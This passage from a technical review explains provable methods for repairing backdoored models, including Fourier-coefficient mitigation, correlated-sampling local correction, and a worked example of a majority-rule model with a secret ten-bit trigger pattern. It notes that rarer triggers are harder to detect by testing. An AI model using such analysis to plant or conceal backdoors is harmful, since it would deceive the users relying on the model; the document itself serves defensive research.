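The full result, Theorem 6.3 in the paper, covers uniformly random inputs and labels between −1 and 1. If some τ-heavy function has squared error at most ε₀, with ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)², then the procedure is secure for every suspect model with squared error at most ε₀. The new model's squared error is at most ε₁ with overwhelming probability, for any ε₁ above ε₀ that the defender chooses. The number of clean examples is of the order of

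(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)),

and the number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and s.

Corollary 6.5 translates this into error rates for two classes. A wrong answer has a squared error of 4, because the labels 1 and −1 are 2 apart. The limit on the error rate therefore becomes ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)², and ε₁ has to exceed 4ε₀. If the defender accepts a model with an error of 0.1%, the repaired model's error could be guaranteed to stay below a limit slightly above 0.4%.

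Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why this technique can't allow a squared error of τ². If the true rule has two coefficients of size τ, an attacker allowed that much error can delete either one from the model. The list then lacks the deleted coefficient, so the output depends on the attacker's choice.

The new model can also be used to partly check the label assumption. If all its coefficients are at least τ in size and its squared error on fresh clean examples is at most ε₀, then the model is itself a τ-heavy function close to the labels, which is what the theorem requires. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that such checks may be possible for some tasks but don't work one out. The check here doesn't test whether the inputs are uniformly random.

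### A backdoor in a majority rule

Suppose inputs are strings of 20 random bits and the true label is the majority of the first three. The supplier delivers a model that follows this rule unless the last ten bits match a secret pattern, in which case it gives the opposite answer. One input in 1,024 matches the pattern, so the model's error is 0.098%. With τ = ½, the corollary allows an error of up to (1/24)², or 0.174%, so it applies to this model.

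The backdoor changes f(x) · χ_S(x) by 2 on 0.098% of inputs, so no coefficient can change by more than about 0.002. The coefficients have the following sizes.

| Parity functions | True rule | Backdoored model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ | 0.5 | 0.499 | About 0.5 |
| 4,092 that include pattern bits | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| The other 1,044,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backdoor adds thousands of tiny coefficients and slightly reduces the four large ones. The mitigator uses a cut-off between 0.25 and 0.33, so it lists the same four sets as it would for a model without a backdoor.

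With 1,000 clean examples, each of the four estimates is typically off by about 0.03. The sign of the sum can be wrong only if the four errors add up to at least 1, which has a probability below one in a trillion. Otherwise, the repaired model returns the majority of the first three bits on every input, including those with the secret pattern. The defender doesn't learn the pattern or whether there was one.

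The accuracy test takes more data than the repair. On 20,000 test examples, this model would make about 20 mistakes, compared with about 35 for a model at the limit. A defender who studied the 20 mistakes might notice the pattern and detect this backdoor. On longer inputs, the attacker could use a 100-bit pattern, which would almost never appear in a test, but that backdoor couldn't move any coefficient by more than 2⁻⁹⁹. A rarer trigger makes the backdoor harder to detect but easier to remove. To change the list, the attacker would have to corrupt far more answers, and the model would then fail the accuracy test.

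The new model consists only of four sets and four numbers estimated from clean data, so it has no dormant backdoor to reactivate, unlike the repaired networks that Min and colleagues retrained.

However, this example doesn't show any saving, because the defender could have found the three relevant bits by checking which individual bits correlate with the labels in the 1,000 clean examples.

### The accuracy the guarantee requires

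Goldwasser and colleagues show that mitigation takes less computation than learning for rules of degree log₂ n. A rule's degree is the size of the largest set of positions with a nonzero coefficient. Every rule that depends on only d bits has degree at most d, as does every decision tree that applies at most d tests to any input. For n = 1,000, log₂ n is about 10, so the standard method for learning such a rule from random examples estimates the coefficients of all sets of up to 10 positions, about 2.7 × 10²³ of them. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even the rules that depend on log₂ n bits from random examples. The mitigator runs in polynomial time because it can query a good enough model.

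The difficulty lies in "good enough". A two-class rule of degree d can have coefficients as small as 2^(1−d), so the mitigator has to use that value for τ. For degree log₂ n, this is 2/n. With n = 1,000, τ is 0.002, and the corollary requires an error below

(0.002/12)² ≈ 0.00000003,

or about 3 mistakes in 100 million. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the defender would need more than 100 million labelled examples on which the model makes no mistake at all. The same limit applies to the labels. If one label in a million departs from the rule at random, the guarantee doesn't apply.

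The squared error in the proof accounts for part of this strictness. For models that output only 1 or −1, the counting argument from the majority example gives a better limit. The suspect model and h each disagree with at most a share ε₀ of the labels, so they disagree with each other on at most 2ε₀ of inputs. Each disagreement changes f(x) · χ_S(x) by 2, so no coefficient differs by more than 4ε₀. This is at most τ/3 when ε₀ ≤ τ/12, without the square. The rest of the proof relies only on the list being correct, so the same procedure should work with this larger error. Goldwasser and colleagues don't state this version. Their theorem also covers models with outputs between −1 and 1, which let an attacker make small changes on every input.

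| Degree of the rule | Smallest possible coefficient (τ) | Error limit in the corollary, (τ/12)² | Error limit by counting, τ/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.043% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.0027% | 0.52% |
| 7 | 1/64 | 0.00017% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.0000026% | 0.016% |

For n = 1,000 and degree log₂ n, counting greatly raises the limit, to about 1 mistake in 6,000. The model must still be 99.98% accurate, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks in the repair experiments mostly had clean accuracies between 85% and 95%.

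Small coefficients also increase the amount of clean data needed. With τ = 0.002, s = 40 and a target error of 1%, the formula gives over a billion examples, ignoring its constant factor. The defender would need far fewer for a rule that depends on only ten bits. The list shows which ten bits matter, and about 15,000 clean examples would almost certainly include all 1,024 combinations of them, so the defender could read off the label for each.

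The limits depend on τ, not directly on input length. A single parity function has one coefficient, of size 1, however many bits it involves, so the corollary allows an error of 0.69% for inputs of any length. Cryptographers believe learning long parity functions from noisy random examples is infeasible, so a suspect model with realistic accuracy would be very useful in this case.

Few practical tasks have uniformly random inputs, though. A 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white scan of a handwritten digit is a string of 784 bits, but a random string of that length looks like static. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm would therefore query a digit classifier almost entirely on static. A classifier can be accurate on real digits whatever it answers on static, so the attacker could choose those answers to control the list the algorithm produces.

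## Provable correction of single predictions, and its limits

A defender can correct a model's answer to one input at a time instead of rebuilding the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this local mitigation and cover it in the same paper that introduced the Fourier method. Their local mitigators apply to models that output numbers, such as a price or a credit limit, when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender queries the suspect model at random points and uses the results to calculate the answer for the input of interest, ignoring the model's own answer to that input.

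The guarantee covers every input x*, including one the attacker had in mind when building the model. Here the attacker can choose x* but not the task, whereas in the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random.

In the linear case, the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded region X in n dimensions. X must be convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let h be a linear function, possibly with a constant term. If h and the suspect model f are each within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs, then for every x* in X the mitigator's answer y* satisfies

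Pr[|y* − h(x*)| > δ] ≤ 4e⁻ˢ,

where s is the security parameter. The function h depends only on the task, so it serves as the canonical model. This security is weaker than in the Fourier method, because the attacker may still affect the answer as long as it stays within δ of h(x*).

### Why the parity trick fails on a bounded region

The classic way to correct a parity function is to add the program's answers at two random points. For a linear function without a constant term, the equivalent is

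f(u) + f(x* − u), with u drawn uniformly from X.

If the answers at u and x* − u are both right, u cancels out. The answer at u is right 99% of the time, but that rate isn't guaranteed at x* − u, because x* − u isn't uniformly distributed over X. Suppose X is the interval from 0 to 1 and x* = 0.2. Then x* − u lies between −0.8 and 0.2, so it falls outside X 80% of the time. If X is instead a 100-dimensional ball and x* is halfway between the centre and the surface, x* − u falls outside X about 99% of the time.

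An accuracy test on ordinary inputs does not check the model's answers outside X, so the supplier can choose those answers freely. When x* − u falls inside X, it lands in a region that depends on x*, and an attacker who knows x* can concentrate the errors there. Parity functions avoid this problem because binary addition wraps around, which keeps both queries uniformly random.

### Two random points in line with the input

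Vafa and colleagues introduce the solution with an older method from coding theory, which uses arithmetic modulo a prime number. The defender picks a random direction b and queries the model at x* + b, x* + 2b and so on. Each of these points is uniformly distributed, because b is. For a linear function, two points are enough:

h(x*) = 2h(x* + b) − h(x* + 2b).

With ordinary real numbers, equal steps along a line would soon leave X, and the points would not be uniformly distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the distances differently, in a procedure they call correlated sampling:

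1. Draw a point x uniformly from X.
2. Draw a straight line from x* through x to the boundary of X, and call its length t.
3. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and place another point x′ on the line at distance t · U^(1/n) from x*.

Both x and x′ are uniformly distributed over X, even though they lie on a line with x*. To see why, picture a thin cone with its tip at x*. Its cross-section at distance r is proportional to r^(n−1), so most of its volume is far from the tip. If a uniformly random point lands in this cone, its distance from x* has the density

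n · r^(n−1)/tⁿ, for r between 0 and t.

The third step draws a new distance from the same density and keeps the direction, so the new point is also uniformly distributed. Because X is convex, the line stays inside X until it reaches the boundary.

Placing x′ uniformly along the line would give the wrong distribution. If x* is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of the points chosen this way would lie within half a radius of the centre. That inner ball contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without any measurable loss of accuracy.

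### Extrapolating back to the input

Along the line, h changes at a constant rate, so its values at two points determine its value at x*. If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate is

(r · f(x′) − r′ · f(x)) / (r − r′).

The defender repeats this with 320s pairs of points and discards any pair for which r/(r − r′) exceeds 4n in absolute value, because such closely spaced points magnify errors too much. The answer is the median of the remaining estimates. With s = 10, this takes 6,400 queries and fails less than 0.02% of the time, regardless of the input's dimension.

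Corrupting the model near x* defeats randomized smoothing, but it doesn't help the attacker here. Suppose x* is the centre of the 100-dimensional ball and the attacker corrupts every answer within 90% of the radius. That region holds only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the volume, so the queries almost never land in it. Choosing another shape doesn't help either, because each query is uniformly distributed over X and lands in a region covering 1% of the inputs only 1% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, even after the defender discards some pairs, each remaining estimate has at least a two-thirds chance of being within 0.9δ of h(x*). The median of these estimates is then almost certain to be that close.

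The main cost is that extrapolation magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, x and x′ are typically at about 99% of the line's length from x*, but less than 1% of that length from each other. Extending the line back to x* can multiply an error in either answer more than a hundredfold. For n = 100, a prediction good to 0.1 therefore needs a model good to

0.1/(20 × 100) = 0.00005

on 99% of inputs, and the true labels must be equally close to a linear function. On this basis, a bank that wants each credit limit to be right to within $1,000 would need a model that is right to within 50 cents on 99% of applications.

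The method may also save little labelled data. The correction uses no labelled examples, while fitting a linear function takes a number proportional to n. But the defender must first check the model's accuracy, and confirming with 95% confidence that it is accurate enough on 99% of inputs takes about 300 labelled examples, even if the model passes on all of them. With n = 100, 101 examples with exact labels would determine the linear function completely. The method saves labelled data only when n is in the hundreds or more, and the model must then be even more precise.

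### Removing the remaining bias

An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted range. Suppose again that x* is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, this time with a radius of 1, and that the supplier adds

0.001 × (1 − distance from x*)

to every correct answer. On 99% of inputs the distance is more than 0.955, so the change is less than 0.00005 and the model meets the accuracy condition. Because the change is linear in the distance, every pair of points gives an estimate that is exactly 0.001 too high. Taking the median can't remove an error that all the estimates share.

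Rounding can limit this influence. The defender adds a random offset between 0 and βδ to the answer, then rounds down to a multiple of βδ. Two answers less than δ apart round to the same number unless the offset falls in one particular interval shorter than δ, which happens with probability at most 1/β. With δ = 0.1 and β = 20, the attacker has at most about a 5% chance of changing the result. However, the result is always a multiple of 2 and may be off by as much as 2.1.

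Goldwasser and colleagues also give an improved mitigator that corrects the bias using labelled examples. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is benign:

y = h(x) + η,

where the noise η doesn't depend on x, is symmetric about zero and is rarely large. The suspect model can still be malicious.

For each pair of points, the defender now uses the true label at x and the model's answer at x′. The estimate is h(x*) plus symmetric noise and a bias caused by the model's error at x′. To cancel the bias, the defender takes a separate labelled example, subtracts its label from the model's answer, and multiplies the difference by the corresponding extrapolation factor. This gives a second, independent bias with the same distribution, and subtracting it from the first leaves an error that is symmetric about zero. The expected answer is then exactly h(x*), so the attacker can make the answers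 vary more but can't shift their average.

The improved method combines its estimates by taking the median of each batch and averaging the medians. Statisticians more often take the median of the batch averages, but that would be unsafe here. If a third of the estimates could be arbitrarily wrong, more than half (5/9) of batches of two would contain at least one wrong estimate, and a single huge value can ruin a batch's average.

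With about √n · ln n labelled examples, the improved method turns a model error of δ/n into a prediction error of δ/n^(1/10), provided n is large enough. The benefit grows slowly, since n^(1/10) is only about 2.5 for n = 10,000. The proof is also far from useful at that size. It bounds the chance of exceeding the error limit by

4 exp(−(ln s)²/1152),

where s is now also the number of labelled examples. This is above 1, and so rules nothing out, until s reaches about 2 × 10¹⁷. The method may do much better than its proof, but the part of the guarantee that matters at realistic sizes is the absence of bias.

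### Curves instead of straight lines

The same approach works for polynomials. Along a line through x*, a polynomial of degree d in n variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in one variable, so its values at d + 1 points determine it. The defender draws d + 1 points on the line by correlated sampling, fits a degree-d polynomial to the model's outputs at those points, and evaluates it at x*. They repeat this on many lines and take the median.

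The savings in labelled data can now be large, because a polynomial in many variables has a great many coefficients. But errors also grow much faster. To predict to within δ, the theorem requires a model that is accurate to within

δ / (4(80nd²)^d)

on all but 1/(20d) of inputs. The following values are for n = 100 and a prediction good to 0.1. The first row uses the linear theorem, which has a better constant.

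| Degree | Coefficients to learn from scratch | Queries per line | Model error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 2 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 3 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 176,851 | 4 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

For degree 3, the permitted error is smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1. No neural network could meet this condition in practice, although the constants in the proof are probably larger than necessary.

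Some growth in the error is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two possible true rules on a ball of radius 1. One is always 0, and the other is

(1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2),

where d is even and ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The rules differ by 1 at the centre, but almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, where both are close to 0. With n = 10,000 and d = 4, they differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of the inputs. If the suspect model always outputs 0, it is accurate to within 0.0001 under either rule. A defender who only queries this model can't tell which rule is true, so whatever they answer at the centre will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

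In this example, the error must grow by a factor of at least 5,000, while the theorem allows a factor of about 10²⁹, so a better method might achieve a factor in between. The lower bound applies only to a defender who has to recover the true rule. Secure mitigation requires only that the answer be close to some canonical function and accurate on average, and it isn't known whether a defender with this goal can avoid the growth in error.

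An earlier method by Arora and colleagues (2023) also corrects polynomials over the real numbers and works when the input distribution is unknown. But it assumes that the program is nearly right on every input, which rules out backdoors, and its errors grow exponentially faster than those in the theorem above.

### When querying the model saves nothing

All these methods require knowledge of the input distribution. This is partly unavoidable, because a general method that works for every distribution can't be more efficient than learning from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a result by Feldman (2009) about learners that can obtain the label of any chosen input.

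Suppose such a learner works for every input distribution. Someone who has only random labelled examples can collect a moderately large sample and run the learner on it as if it were the entire population. When the learner queries an input in the sample, they look up its label. They can return any label for other inputs, which have probability zero in this small population. If the sample is large enough, a model that does well on it also does well on the real population. The learner's queries therefore save at most a constant factor.

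This limits mitigation because the suspect model might label every input correctly. Querying it is then the same as asking for true labels, so a mitigator that worked for every distribution would also be a learner of this kind. The argument doesn't apply to the mitigators described here, because they work only for uniformly distributed inputs, and a finite sample is very far from uniform. It also leaves open whether a defender could do better by inspecting the model's weights.

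Knowing the input distribution isn't enough if the labels have no structure. Suppose the inputs are random 20-bit strings and a separate coin toss fixes each one's true label. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples and 100,000 queries to an honest model knows the labels of at most 101,000 of the 1,048,576 strings and has to guess the rest. A learner could know as many labels from about 106,000 random labelled examples, since few of them would be repeats. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in general, a learner can match the defender with twice as many random examples as the defender's examples and queries combined, as long as the defender sees at most a modest share of all inputs.

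This comparison gives a query and a labelled example equal weight. In practice, a query may need almost no resources, while a label may need an expert's time. But a defender can't repair the model by copying its answers, because that copies the backdoor too. Correcting one answer using others is possible only if the labels of different inputs are related, which random labels are not.

### What images and text lack

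To use one of these mitigators, a defender must know the distribution of ordinary inputs well enough to generate new ones in line with any given input. The defender must also know what kind of formula the true labels follow, though not its coefficients.

Photographs don't meet the first requirement, that inputs be uniformly distributed over a convex region, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure, not an ordinary photograph. Points on a line through a stop sign would mostly be meaningless mixtures of pixels, which cause the same problem as static does for the Fourier method. No one knows a low-degree algebraic formula that maps pixels to "stop sign" either. Even if a linear formula existed, a prediction accurate to within 0.1 would require a model accurate to within about 0.0000016, because even a small CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers.

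The linear mitigator is also difficult to apply to classification. A label of 1 or −1 jumps at the boundary between classes, so it isn't close to a linear function even when the boundary is flat. The mitigator would need a numerical score that varies linearly with the input, and the accuracy test would need true values of that score to compare with the model's.

Text is even further from meeting these conditions, because there are no points on a straight line between two sentences. A defender could work with embeddings instead, but the untrusted model often produces the embeddings. In slides for an April 2026 lecture, Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful sense.

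The closest practical match may be a network trained to imitate an engineering simulation. The customer can choose each input's range and sample uniformly from it, and the output may be close to a polynomial. But if there are only a few inputs, the customer could fit the polynomial directly to a modest number of simulation runs. With many inputs, fitting takes far more runs, but the mitigator also requires a much more accurate model.

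### Later work

Later research has mostly addressed related questions. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies a setting where the defender trains their own model and the attacker sends inputs designed to fool it. The defender succeeds either by answering correctly (a form of mitigation) or by flagging these inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones (a form of detection).

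Gluch and colleagues prove that every classification task that can be learned with limited computation has either a successful defence or an attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders. The result requires one side to have roughly the square of the other's computing resources, for example a million units against a thousand.

Their result for generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers, is more relevant to the distinction between global and local mitigation. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender who does extra work after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained on the same budget. In one version, the defender trains on about K examples and collects about √K more once the input arrives. This suggests that correcting single answers can sometimes achieve more than publishing a clean model.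 However, the task is artificial, and nobody has tampered with the defender's model, so the theorem doesn't show how to repair a backdoored one.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows that a detector that is reliable against changes of up to ε can be turned into a classifier that is reliable against changes of up to ε/2. Given a suspicious input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original clean input is within this range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the original, where the detector accepts only correctly labelled inputs. But the search can take an infeasible amount of computation, so this is not a practical way to correct predictions.

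There appears to be no published test of the local or global mitigators on a real neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues included no experiments in the paper that introduced the mitigators, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models. They suggest looking for broader families of tasks with suitable structure, and for methods that use the model's architecture or weights. Vafa and colleagues ask whether self-reduction could be combined with randomized smoothing, and in April 2026 they still listed the methods' practical performance as an open question.
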